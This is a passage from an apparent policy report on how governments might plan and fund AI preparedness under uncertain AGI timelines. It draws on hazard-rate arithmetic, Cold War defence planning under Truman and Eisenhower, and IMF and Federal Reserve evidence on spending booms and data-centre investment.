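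Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use different timelines for different policies. They argue for assuming short timelines in security, so the November forecasts matter most there, while their case for steady research funding does not depend on any forecast. Governments can adjust help for displaced workers as jobs and wages visibly change, and the panel's test of a product on sale is a better guide to those changes. But unemployment insurance and retraining systems take years to legislate, so a government has to build them before it sees the job losses. A ministry will therefore probably need at least two planning assumptions, one for security and one for the labour market.

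### From a median to a chance in each period

If the hazard rate is constant and the median is *m* years away, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*). With a median 24 years away, like the panel's 2050, the chance within five years is 1 − 0.5^(5/24), or 13 percent, and the hazard rate is 2.8 percent a year. With a median four years away, roughly the case if Patel's 2030 is treated as a median, the five-year chance is 58 percent and the hazard rate is 16 percent a year.

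Suppose a ministry weights the two views equally and, for illustration, treats them as forecasts of the same event. Its estimate of the five-year chance is then 36 percent, the average of 13 and 58. Averaging the medians instead would give a median of 14 years and a five-year chance of only 22 percent, which understates the near-term risk by more than a third.

| Years from now | Median 24 years, constant hazard | Median 4 years, constant hazard | 50:50 mixture, constant hazards | 50:50 mixture, rising hazards |
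|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6% | 29% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 to 5 | 8% | 29% | 18% | 26% |
| 6 to 10 | 12% | 24% | 18% | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 19% | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| Later or never | 56% | 3% | 30% | 31% |

The mixture with constant hazards reaches even odds in just under nine years. Its overall hazard rate falls from 9.4 percent in the first year to 7.1 percent in the sixth, because each year in which the threat does not arrive makes the slower view more likely to be right. Some columns do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

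The last column assumes that each view's hazard starts near zero and grows in proportion to time, which changes the formula to 1 − 0.5^((*t*/*m*)²). The medians stay the same. The 24-year view now gives only a 3 percent chance within five years, while the four-year view gives 66 percent. The mixture's five-year chance falls only from 36 to 35 percent, but its two-year chance halves. A ministry could ignore this difference when planning a six-year building programme but would need to account for it in a two-year budget.

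Forecasters' other answers help show which shape they have in mind. After the adjustment for the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the panel's experts put the chance of AGI at about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The average hazard is therefore 1.7 percent a year until 2039, 2.6 percent from then until 2050 and 2.7 percent from then until 2065. At the first of these rates, the chance of AGI within five years is about 8 percent, compared with the 13 percent that the median alone suggests.

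Erdil's numbers appear to imply a yearly hazard that falls over time. A 20 percent chance before 2029 is about 10 percent a year. If AI that beats every human expert also means full automation, the hazard has to drop to about 4 percent a year for the even-odds date to be 2040. A falling hazard would make sense if the current surge of progress either produces such AI soon or runs into limits. Christiano's one-in-three is already a one-year chance. Repeating it for five years would give a total of 87 percent, which Christiano did not forecast.

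### Planning on the median

A median makes a poor deadline because the event comes earlier half the time. A ministry that uses the constant-hazard mixture and aims to be ready in nine years would be accepting an even chance of being too late. It should instead set its deadline from the risk it can accept. If that is 10 percent, the ministry must be ready in about 13 months under the mixture, and in less than four years even under the 24-year view alone.

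Few programmes can deliver in 13 months, but the calculation still shows which measures a ministry should start at once, such as hiring testers, and which will leave a gap however fast it builds. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a plan fails if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival. The distribution can help a ministry decide whether to build towards the early date or hold a steady level, but it does not settle the choice.

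### Forecasters with a stake

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI benefit from forecasts of a particular arrival date. Companies, for example, can raise more money if investors think AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most also tend to make the most aggressive forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

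Campaigners also have a stake. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post where they move their forecast dates earlier. Christiano also wants a pause, but his warning is somewhat more credible because a pause would presumably hurt the company whose board he sits on. Forecasters with a stake can still be right, but a ministry should ask them for their evidence as well as their dates. When weighting forecasts, it can also count each group once, however many of its members speak up.

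### Thin evidence and the missile gap

The public cannot check the METR report that changed many forecast dates in November. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. METR's own range is wide, as it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. A government with legal powers could ask to see the redacted data before it commits money based on the report.

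Evidence about a rival country is usually worse. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. American analysts knew that Soviet factories could build more of these missiles, but they could not tell how many existed because spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 100 of the missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

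American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, but in June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, after analysts had studied more of the pictures, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. Historians now put the number at about four, which means the missile gap favoured the United States. Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for money to speed up the missile submarine programme and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

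The 1958 estimate of Soviet missiles described what the Soviet Union could build with maximum effort, but politicians treated it as a prediction. Forecasts of AI progress "as fast as is technically feasible" are easy to misread in the same way, especially for a rival whose computing centres and budgets are secret. With satellites, analysts cut the estimate by about three quarters in three months, for a small fraction of what the missile programmes cost. A ministry facing an alarming claim about a rival's AI should probably pay for better information before it pays for a matching programme, unless the delay would be dangerous.

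Estimates can also understate a threat. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. When the evidence is thin, a planner should widen the distribution in both directions and record what analysts have observed separately from what they have inferred.

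## Planning for a target date or for the long haul

Two ministries that assign the same probabilities to when a threat will arrive can still plan differently. Target-date planning builds up to peak readiness by the year planners consider most dangerous. Long-haul planning maintains a level of readiness that the country can sustain for decades. The United States built towards a target date from 1950, then switched to the long haul in 1953 while facing the same rival. Its declassified papers record the arguments for both approaches.

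### The year of maximum danger

President Truman received NSC-68 in April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet atomic test. Paul Nitze of the State Department had written most of it. The drafters called the day the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs a "critical date" for the United States. They assumed that about half the bombs sent would reach their targets, so a stockpile of 200 meant roughly 100 hits. *Excerpts from NSC-68* estimates the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950, 45 to 90 in mid-1952, and 200 in mid-1954.

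In its chapter on atomic weapons, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* argues that Soviet leaders might be tempted to launch a surprise attack once they could cancel America's atomic advantage in one blow. Two large arsenals could then provoke a war instead of preventing one. The drafters wanted far stronger air, ground and naval forces, along with air and civil defences, before that point. They also expected the build-up to delay the date, because a better-defended country takes a bigger attack to cripple. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* reproduces, they hoped to see 1954 "pushed into the future."

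NSC-68 combined a target date with an older aim of the National Security Council, a level of readiness that the country could maintain "as long as necessary." But the date shaped the schedule, which soon became tighter. The chapter "NSC-68" in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes how Truman withheld approval until the Korean War broke out in June, then decided to triple the defence budget for the next fiscal year. By the end of 1950, a companion paper in State Department files placed the period of greatest danger "directly before us" and brought the force targets for June 1954 forward to June 1952.

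The National Park Service's history of the arms race puts defence spending at just over $13 billion in 1950 and more than $50 billion three years later. The armed forces grew from fewer than 1.5 million people to 3.3 million within a year of the start of the Korean War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The “New Look”* (2003). Much of the new money paid for the fighting, so these figures overstate what preparing for the target date alone would have cost.

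### Eisenhower's case against a date

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he inherited spending that was due to peak in 1954 and 1955, just as tax cuts already in law reduced revenue. The government would enter the new fiscal year with authority to spend $81 billion it had not yet raised, much of it already under contract. Eisenhower compared this to ordering goods and paying on delivery. A country that builds towards a date places most of its orders early, and a new government can do little to change them.

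Eisenhower (1953) said in his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* that defence could not rest solely on the idea of "a D-day of desperate danger." He argued that Americans lived "not in an instant of danger but in an age of danger" and needed a defence they could bear indefinitely.

His advisers argued over this in October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records the Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, saying that a country could stand many things for one year that it could not stand for ten. He argued that the government should spend more than it was spending if it expected an attack within a year, and less if it expected a threat lasting decades. Eisenhower thought Americans would make the sacrifices voluntarily for two or three years but not indefinitely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff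 wanted to meet the Soviet threat even if doing so changed the American way of life. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that nobody had given the council precise estimates of what an adequate defence would cost.

Humphrey's argument depends on the hazard rate. A high chance of attack in the next year that then drops sharply favours a short, expensive effort, while a moderate chance that persists for twenty years favours a level of spending the country can sustain. The council had no agreed probabilities, so its members argued about budgets when their underlying disagreement was about how long the danger would last.

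The policy they adopted, NSC 162/2, followed a review called Project Solarium and became known as the New Look. In the covering note, the National Security Council (1953) stated that it did not contemplate "any fixed date for D-Day readiness." The policy called for three things at "the lowest feasible cost": a nuclear force able to retaliate massively, American and allied troops ready to meet an initial attack, and a "mobilization base," meaning factories and stocks that would let the country expand its forces quickly. Eisenhower had explained in May that the faster a country can mobilise, the smaller the standing forces it has to pay for.

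Even after the target date was dropped, the military had to "get ready and stay ready," as Eisenhower described its task. He called this a "floating D-Day."

The council judged that Soviet bombers could already do serious damage to the United States on one-way missions, but it thought a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely before mid-1955, a period that included all of NSC-68's critical year. NSC-68 had been broadly right that the capability was coming, but the attack did not follow. Similarly, a forecast that a dangerous AI system will exist by 2028 does not imply that anyone will use it that year.

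The peace of 1954 does not show that the target date was a mistake. The council thought the build-up since 1950 "may well have prevented" further open aggression after Korea, in which case the danger passed because the country had prepared for it.

### Whether the New Look worked

After the Korean War, spending on American forces fell to between $34 billion and $38 billion a year, a quarter to a third below the peak. Aid to allies cost nearly $12 billion a year on top of this. The end of the war would have cut spending under any policy, so not all of the saving was due to the New Look. Spending on the forces was still more than two and a half times its 1950 level, and the armed forces never fell below 2.5 million people before the Vietnam build-up of 1965.

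Eisenhower therefore began his long-haul policy near the peak of Truman's rapid buildup, and he could hold spending steady partly because much of the expansion was already paid for. A ministry that starts with ten AI testers and no secure computing cannot copy him by freezing its budget. It has to build up to an adequate level first, and the American record offers little evidence on how to do that slowly.

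*A New Look for National Security* reviews the case made by historians who admire the policy and reports that defence took a falling share of the budget and of GDP without American strength declining relative to the Soviet Union's. Robert Bowie and Richard Immerman go further, crediting Eisenhower with the basic strategy that the United States followed for three decades and that contributed to the end of the Cold War. Bowie had a stake in that verdict because he had served on the planning board that helped draft the policy.

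Critics point to what the country gave up. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Watson, 1998), describes retaliatory power growing at the expense of balanced conventional forces. General Ridgway and Admiral Carney, the heads of the Army and Navy, opposed the plan. The National Security Council admitted that troops in Western Europe could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning it, and also expected the threat of nuclear war to become less useful against local aggression as both arsenals grew. Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs." The country was therefore spending less on the forces it would need for smaller wars, while relying on weapons that Eisenhower did not intend to use in them.

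There is good evidence that the New Look was affordable but much weaker evidence that it was safe, since the absence of a general war is a single outcome that luck could also explain. A fair comparison would include the risk that the nuclear threat would fail, which did not appear in any budget.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

The argument over AI divides along similar lines. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters think AGI, which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, is imminent and will give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, industry by industry, over many years. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare today's boom to the dot-com bubble.

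The camps would spend money differently. Sprinters would fund huge data centres for training models, power them as fast as possible, and delay other weapons programmes to pay for this. Marathoners care more about running models than training them, so they would build smaller data centres near users. They would also expand the electricity grid and recruit talent from friendly countries. Skeptics would fund AI only where its benefits are clear and would spend more on ships and long-range weapons.

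Webster recommends the marathon, with preparations for a sprint. He calls this a "natural hedge" because the government can raise or lower its effort as events unfold. Skeptics have few hedges beyond watching developments, and if they are wrong, the country may have to spend more to catch up than either other camp would have spent. Sprinters risk hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology that may not arrive, while China strengthens its industry.

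Webster chose the marathon in August 2025 because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. The forecasts of November 2026 make that harder to assume, even though the expert panel's median is still 2050. Webster also names Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the skeptics, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects, which is close to the marathoners' position.

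### The case for an all-out effort

The best-known official proposal for a sprint came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher bar than Webster sets. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

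Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect the technology from foreign spies or be trusted with such powerful weapons. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead would have time to slow down and make its systems safe, but one in a close race would not.

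The argument for sprinting is strongest if a lead is permanent, because a country can recover from overspending but might never get another chance if it comes second. Past forecasts also support sprinting, since AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts predicted. Webster notes that China could be pursuing AGI in secret, in which case a country that waited for public evidence would act too late.

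He also found little public evidence in 2025 that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. A visible sprint could create the race that its planners assume is already under way. Webster expects that in a true sprint Beijing would act aggressively, "even violently," because the loser would face permanent inferiority.

It is also unclear what a national project would add. The $46 billion that the Trump administration requested for government AI infrastructure is about 6 percent of what four American companies were on track to invest in 2026. A government that wanted to reach AGI sooner would probably achieve more by directing the companies' computing power than by buying its own. Security and public control are therefore better reasons for a national project than speed, but a government may be able to get some of both through regulation at much lower cost. Most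 other countries could not win a sprint even if they spent all they could afford.

### Endurance and restraint

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, argues that reaching advanced AI first does not settle the contest. Over many years, the first country to get there benefits but also suffers losses from accidents, misuse and unrest. Jackson says countries should aim for the largest total benefit after subtracting those losses. A country that gets there later but handles accidents better could overtake the first.

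Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower. The result depends heavily on the size of the costs. As an invented example, suppose advanced AI brings any country that has it $100 billion of benefits a year. The winner has costs of $90 billion, leaving $10 billion a year. The runner-up starts three years later with costs of $85.5 billion, leaving $14.5 billion a year, and overtakes the winner in total before the end of the tenth year. If the winner's costs are only $20 billion, the same 5 percent advantage leaves the runner-up with $81 billion a year against $80 billion, and it takes until year 243 to catch up.

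Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents, can therefore determine who comes out ahead in a world where AI does nearly as much harm as good. Jackson accepts that it matters less in futures where AI does less harm. But even there, the cost of sprinting can change the result. In the low-cost example, the winner collects $240 billion during its three-year head start. If the sprint cost more than that, and the runner-up could copy the technology for almost nothing, the runner-up would be ahead from the day it started.

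Jackson's comparison assumes that the winner cannot use its lead to shut others out, while sprinters assume that it can. The two sides disagree mostly about how long a lead lasts, and a ministry can gather evidence on that by tracking how quickly rivals and open-weight developers match each new capability. Countries that never intended to sprint have the most to gain from Jackson's advice. They carry no development debt and can learn from the leaders' mistakes, but accidents abroad may still reach them through shared software and supply chains.

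Lonergan and Jensen's argument for restraint, in their CSIS paper, only partly matches planning for the long haul. They want the United States to stop trying to deter war everywhere and instead fund its economic base, including computing, data, energy and supply chains. Restraint could therefore still mean a great deal of spending on AI capability, much of it private. They hope that drones and software can replace people in the armed forces and allow a smaller defence budget.

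They also favour trade over economic pressure on China, which they say controls 98 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. A government that provoked Beijing by sprinting could lose access to materials it needed for the sprint.

Like the New Look, their plan replaces manpower with technology and relies on nuclear weapons. It shares the New Look's weakness against attacks too small to justify a nuclear response, such as the theft of model weights. A ministry that chose restraint would therefore need another defence against such attacks, and the cost of that defence would reduce its savings.

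### Three postures and three dates

An invented example shows how a ministry could compare the postures. In it, the danger arrives in year 3, 8 or 20 and does $400 billion of damage to an unprotected country.

A ministry that sprints spends $40 billion a year for three years, then $12 billion a year to keep its equipment current. From year 3, it prevents 90 percent of the damage. A ministry that plans for the long haul spends $12 billion a year from the start. It prevents half the damage in year 3 and 90 percent from year 8. A ministry that waits spends nothing for ten years, then $12 billion a year. It has no protection in years 3 and 8, but prevents 90 percent of the damage in year 20.

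The table adds spending to the remaining damage, without discounting. For example, a sprint followed by danger in year 8 costs $120 billion for the build-up, $60 billion for upkeep and $40 billion in damage. Regret is in brackets.

| Posture | Danger in year 3 | Danger in year 8 | Danger in year 20 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | $160bn ($0bn) | $220bn ($84bn) | $364bn ($204bn) | $204bn |
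| Long haul | $236bn ($76bn) | $136bn ($0bn) | $280bn ($120bn) | $120bn |
| Wait | $400bn ($240bn) | $400bn ($264bn) | $160bn ($0bn) | $264bn |

The long haul has the smallest worst-case regret, but whether it also has the lowest expected cost depends on the forecast. The equal mixture of two constant-hazard forecasts, with medians of 24 and 4 years, gives a 36 percent chance of arrival within five years, 18 percent in the next five and 46 percent later. If those three periods stand for the three dates in the table, the expected cost is $238 billion for the long haul, $265 billion for the sprint and $289 billion for waiting.

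A ministry that believed only the forecast with the 4-year median would sprint, at an average cost of $211 billion against $219 billion for the long haul. One that believed only the forecast with the 24-year median would wait, at $220 billion against $257 billion. In this example, the middle course is best because the ministry doesn't know which forecast to believe.

Sprinting beats the long haul when the chance of the early date exceeds 52.5 percent. It costs an extra $84 billion over the first three years, whenever the danger comes, and prevents an extra $160 billion of damage only if the danger comes early. The threshold is 84 divided by 160. Waiting beats the long haul only when the late date is very likely. If the other two dates are equally likely, the chance of the late date has to exceed about 64 percent.

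These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the damage. If the danger would do $800 billion of damage instead of $400 billion, sprinting beats planning for the long haul once the chance of the early date reaches 26 percent, so the mixed forecast would justify a sprint. If it would do $200 billion, sprinting is never the better choice. People who think the loser of the race loses permanently are in effect assuming enormous damage, and will want to sprint even when they consider an early date unlikely. A ministry should ask them to justify that estimate.

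The table also leaves out two effects that would count against sprinting. Discounting would shrink the later costs and make waiting look better, and the table's dates stay the same even if a sprint provokes a rival.

### Whether the middle course is really a hedge

Unlike the long haul in the table, Webster's version speeds up after a warning, so it should do better if the warning comes in time. Suppose the danger will arrive in year 3 and a warning comes at the end of year 1. The ministry has spent $12 billion by then, and it spends $40 billion a year for the next two years. If the sprint finishes in time, it prevents 90 percent of the damage and the total cost is $132 billion, less than sprinting from the start. If the sprint finishes too late to help, the ministry still suffers half the damage and the total cost is $292 billion, more than if it had ignored the warning.

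If the danger comes early, the late sprint is better than staying on the steady course if it has more than a 35 percent chance of finishing in time. It is better than having sprinted from the start only if that chance is above 82.5 percent. False alarms further reduce the late sprint's value, because each two-year sprint costs $56 billion more than carrying on as before.

The chance of finishing in time depends on how long officials take to notice the sign, the legislature takes to grant the money, and contractors and trainers take to do the work. If these steps take 6, 9 and 24 months, the sprint needs 39 months, but the example allows only 24, so the hedge fails. A ministry that had already secured sites, power and legal authority might cut the delays to 3, 3 and 12 months and finish six months early.

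All three delays are realistic. Webster warns that AI progress is hard to observe and recognise promptly, although he makes this point against the skeptics, not his own plan. The stopgap funding of autumn 2026 suggests that the money could also be slow to arrive.

The Korean War is the most encouraging precedent. The United States more than doubled its armed forces within a year, partly because Truman already had Nitze's plan when the fighting started. But the country could draft soldiers faster than it could build aircraft, and in mid-1953 it was still waiting for billions of dollars' worth of equipment. It also had a war abroad to warn it, whereas the first clear sign of an AI threat could be an attack on the country itself.

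The New Look's planners budgeted for the mobilization base because they did not assume they could sprint whenever they needed to. This base consisted of factories that could expand or switch quickly to war production, reserve stocks to last until they did, and stockpiles of scarce materials. Webster similarly suggests that marathoners could prepare the ground for a very large AGI data-centre campus before deciding to build it.

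For AI, a ministry could prepare sites with grid connections, agree prices in advance for extra computing power, and ask the legislature for emergency funds that it can release after a specified event. It could then rehearse the sprint and time it. Some capacity, such as a team of experienced testers with security clearances, takes years to build however much money is spent. The ministry has to fund this capacity at full strength from the start, even if it plans everything else for the long haul.

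## Setting a total the economy can carry

After choosing between a short surge and sustained spending, a ministry still has to decide how much to spend. Eisenhower's council argued about how much the American economy could bear, but it had no agreed estimate. Economists now have far more evidence, mostly from military build-ups.

A government that buys more adds to demand. Output rises if workers and factories are idle, and prices rise if they are already busy. The multiplier is the ratio of extra output to extra government spending. With a multiplier of 1, spending $1 billion raises GDP by $1 billion, so households and firms still have as much as before. With a multiplier of 0.5, they give up $500 million worth of goods. Money spent on imports mostly raises output abroad.

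Borrowing supports demand more than raising taxes or cutting other programmes, but it adds to public debt and can push up interest rates for everyone else. Conigrave and Shin warn in *Fiscal and macroeconomic impacts of defence spending* (2026) that higher rates and later budget cuts may cancel the early boost. Raising taxes avoids the debt but leaves people with less to spend. SUERF's *Financing Europe’s defence buildup*, which models a permanent increase using French data, finds that taxes on labour discourage work and taxes on capital reduce investment, while taxes on consumption distort the economy less. Cutting other programmes avoids new debt and higher taxes, but the people who relied on those programmes lose them.

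Long-run productivity depends more on what the government buys. The ESM's *Security at what cost?* finds much smaller returns from personnel, maintenance and imported equipment than from research and equipment bought within the euro area.

### What 215 build-ups did

The broadest evidence comes from *Defense Spending* (2026), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook*. The researchers found 215 booms in defence spending in data covering 164 countries since 1946. They counted a boom whenever the two-year moving average of a country's defence spending rose by at least 1 percentage point of GDP, and they ended the boom when spending fell as a share of GDP.

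The average boom lasted nearly three years and raised defence spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP. That duration covers only the build-up, and spending stayed elevated in many countries for much longer. In the chapter's online annexes, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) call a boom temporary if spending returned to its old share of GDP within ten years, and only 103 of the 215 booms meet that definition.

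Governments borrowed about two-thirds of the money. In the first year, deficits widened by 1.1 percentage points of GDP, while revenue rose by only 0.2 points. Governments financed temporary booms entirely by borrowing for the first three years, but covered about half the cost of permanent ones with revenue.

Within three years, public debt had risen by about 7 points of GDP more than in countries without a boom. This average is a poor guide for a country at peace, because debt rose by 14 points in wartime booms, which make up nearly half of all the booms, and did not rise on average in peacetime ones.

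Peacetime booms raised GDP by more than 3 percent, with the gain appearing after about two years. Consumer prices rose by almost 3.6 percent relative to countries without a boom, but that effect faded. The IMF compares the GDP gain with an average peacetime boom of 2.7 points, which implies a multiplier close to 1. The annexes give an average of only 2.1 points, which would imply a multiplier of at least 1.4.

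The lower multiplier is probably safer for planning. The IMF also estimates a multiplier of about 1 from 59 spending booms that foreign threats or alliances triggered, where a strong economy is less likely to have caused the spending. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the booms by cause, and the researchers checked its answers.

The chapter also simulates Europe's current build-up, which starts with borrowing and phases in savings later. The multiplier is about 0.8, falling to 0.7 if governments make the savings at once. If central banks hold interest rates down, the multiplier exceeds 1, but inflation rises by half a percentage point.

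On average, the booms did not clearly displace other public spending. But in the quarter of booms funded mainly by cuts, non-defence spending fell by more than 20 percent in real terms within three years, and social spending fell by about 1 percent of GDP. Among 4.6 million firms in 41 countries, investment became harder to finance when a boom coincided with rising public debt. Productivity rose after booms, but the short-run gain may only mean that factories were running closer to capacity.

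### Why AI spending may behave differently

None of the 215 booms was an AI programme, and most AI programmes are far too small to count as a boom. The $46 billion that the Trump administration requested for government AI infrastructure is about 0.14 percent of American GDP. Britain spends about 0.002 percent of GDP on its AI Security Institute, so it could increase that budget tenfold without any measurable effect on inflation or debt. Only large capability or defence programmes come near the limits that the IMF studied.

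AI spending would also buy different things from defence spending. In NATO and EU countries, about 80 percent of defence spending goes on personnel, services and supplies. A computing centre consists mostly of equipment, and few countries make the chips. Poland is a closer comparison because it imported perhaps 80 percent of the equipment for its military build-up, which raised defence spending from 2.2 percent of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 4.5 percent in 2025. The IMF judges that the build-up probably added little to Polish growth.

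The sample creates further doubts because emerging and developing economies account for 88 percent of the booms. Governments also find it easier to build up when revenue is already growing, so some of the growth that follows a boom might have happened anyway. *Macroeconomic Impacts of EU Defense Spending* (Furceri, Juarros and colleagues, 2026) adds that multipliers may fall below past estimates when many countries build up together, as they are doing with AI.

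AI spending could be better for growth than the military record suggests, because the same systems may raise productivity throughout the economy. The IMF's data cannot show whether this is true, and they do not measure how much safer the military spending made people.

### Borrowing for a surge, taxing for a permanent programme

The standard theory of how to pay comes from the economist Robert Barro. Barro, in *On the Determination of the Public Debt*, argues that a government should keep its expected tax rate constant and let borrowing absorb temporary changes in spending. It should borrow for a war and raise taxes for a permanent programme. A later paper by Barro writes the limit on the government's choices as:

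∫ *τ*(*t*) *y*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* = ∫ *g*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* + *b*(0)

Here *τ* is the tax rate, *y* is taxable income, *g* is spending before interest, *r* is the interest rate and *b*(0) is the debt at the start. The present value of all future taxes has to cover the present value of all future spending plus the existing debt. Borrowing can delay taxes but does not reduce their total present value.

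Timing matters because high tax rates do disproportionate harm. Feldstein (1984), in *Debt and Taxes in the Theory of Public Finance*, describes the usual reasoning that many small tax rises discourage less work and investment than one large rise. Suppose a government already taxes 25 percent of income, and the harm grows with the square of the rate. A war then costs 30 percent of income a year for three years. Paying for it during the war requires a 55 percent rate, which adds 3 × (55² − 25²), or 7,200 units of harm. Spreading the cost over thirty years requires a 28 percent rate and adds 4,770 units, about a third less, ignoring interest.

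For a programme costing 1 percent of income, the same calculation gives 153 and 150 units. So tax smoothing, which is a strong reason to borrow for a war, is a weak reason to borrow for AI. The main risk with a programme of this size is that the government borrows for a surge in spending that it expects to be short but that turns out to be permanent.

That mistake is easy to make when the threat timeline is uncertain, because a three-year surge and a twenty-year programme can have identical first budgets. Under the constant-hazard mixture of forecasts, a programme that has to run until the danger arrives has a 36 percent chance of lasting five years or less and a 30 percent chance of lasting more than twenty. It may have to continue even after that, since a country that has suffered one AI-assisted attack will presumably expect more.

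A report from the Kiel Institute, a German economics think tank, argues that even permanent military build-ups should start with borrowing because the equipment lasts a long time. The argument is weak for chips, which age so quickly that taxpayers would still be paying for them after the government had replaced them.

### Keyserling and the British Treasury

Leon Keyserling, who chaired President Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, believed that growth could pay for a military build-up. He thought the Second World War had shown that the American economy could expand fast enough for the country to arm on a huge scale and keep living standards high. NSC-68 made the same case and projected that national output would rise from about $255 billion in 1949 to $300 billion within a few years.

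Output grew quickly during the Korean War, but Congress also raised taxes sharply, consumer prices rose by about 8 percent in 1951, and the government imposed wage and price controls. The IMF's multiplier suggests why growth alone did not pay for the buildup. If $1 of spending adds $1 to output and the government collects a quarter of that in tax, it recovers only 25 cents. Keyserling's argument is stronger when many workers are idle or when the spending permanently raises productivity.

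British officials took the opposite view in the 1930s. Until 1932, governments told the armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. When rearmament began, the Treasury reasoned that Britain could defeat Germany only in a long war, which would require gold and foreign currency to pay for imports. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, told the Cabinet that economic stability was a "fourth arm of defence" beside the navy, army and air force.

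British defence spending rose from just over £100 million in 1933 to nearly £400 million in 1938, but the Treasury limited what each service could order. Ministers put fighters and air defence ahead of an army that could fight on the Continent, and reversed that choice only in early 1939.

The Kiel Institute's *Historical data show* (2025) calls the "fiscal first" policy a serious mistake that left Britain underprepared. But the Treasury has a reasonable defence. Factories were short of skilled workers and machine tools, so more spending might have raised prices faster than it produced aircraft. The fighters that ministers favoured helped win the Battle of Britain in 1940. By early 1941 Britain had almost run out of gold and dollars, as the Treasury had feared, and depended on American aid.

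The policy worked least well where preparation took a long time. Britain could not train and equip a large army in the few months between its change of mind and the war, however much it then spent. This is another reason for a ministry with a tight AI budget to pay first for capacity that is slow to build, such as testers with security clearance.

### What data centres have added to American GDP

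The private AI boom provides a test of what a large public programme might do. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the increase had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

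Imports explain most of the gap. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the added spending went abroad, including close to 90 percent of spending on computers and about 10 percent of spending on construction. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or roughly 0.3 percent, in the domestic economy. Share prices also rose during the boom, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, bringing the total effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP.

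The import share is uncertain. The Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) puts it at almost 100 percent for high-tech equipment in 2025, or about 60 percent on a net basis. An estimate by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, comes close to Furman's assumption. Tedeschi estimates that computer spending added 1.7 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, but only 0.4 after subtracting imports.

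A government that bought the same equipment should therefore expect a multiplier closer to 0.25 than to 1, with growth covering very little of the cost. Money for testers' and researchers' salaries would mostly stay in the country.

The boom also coincided with weaker investment elsewhere. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction of commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power projects fell 13 percent in real terms. High interest rates have causes besides AI, so AI may not explain the whole decline. But the economy was at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target, so there would be little spare capacity for a new public programme.

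### Chips and power

Shortages of particular goods could limit an AI programme long before public debt does. Rugaber reports in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026) that some memory chips will cost as much as 400 percent more at the end of 2026 than they did in 2024. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI-related price rises have been large enough to lift overall inflation. They expect prices to rise further for a time as demand exceeds what manufacturers can produce.

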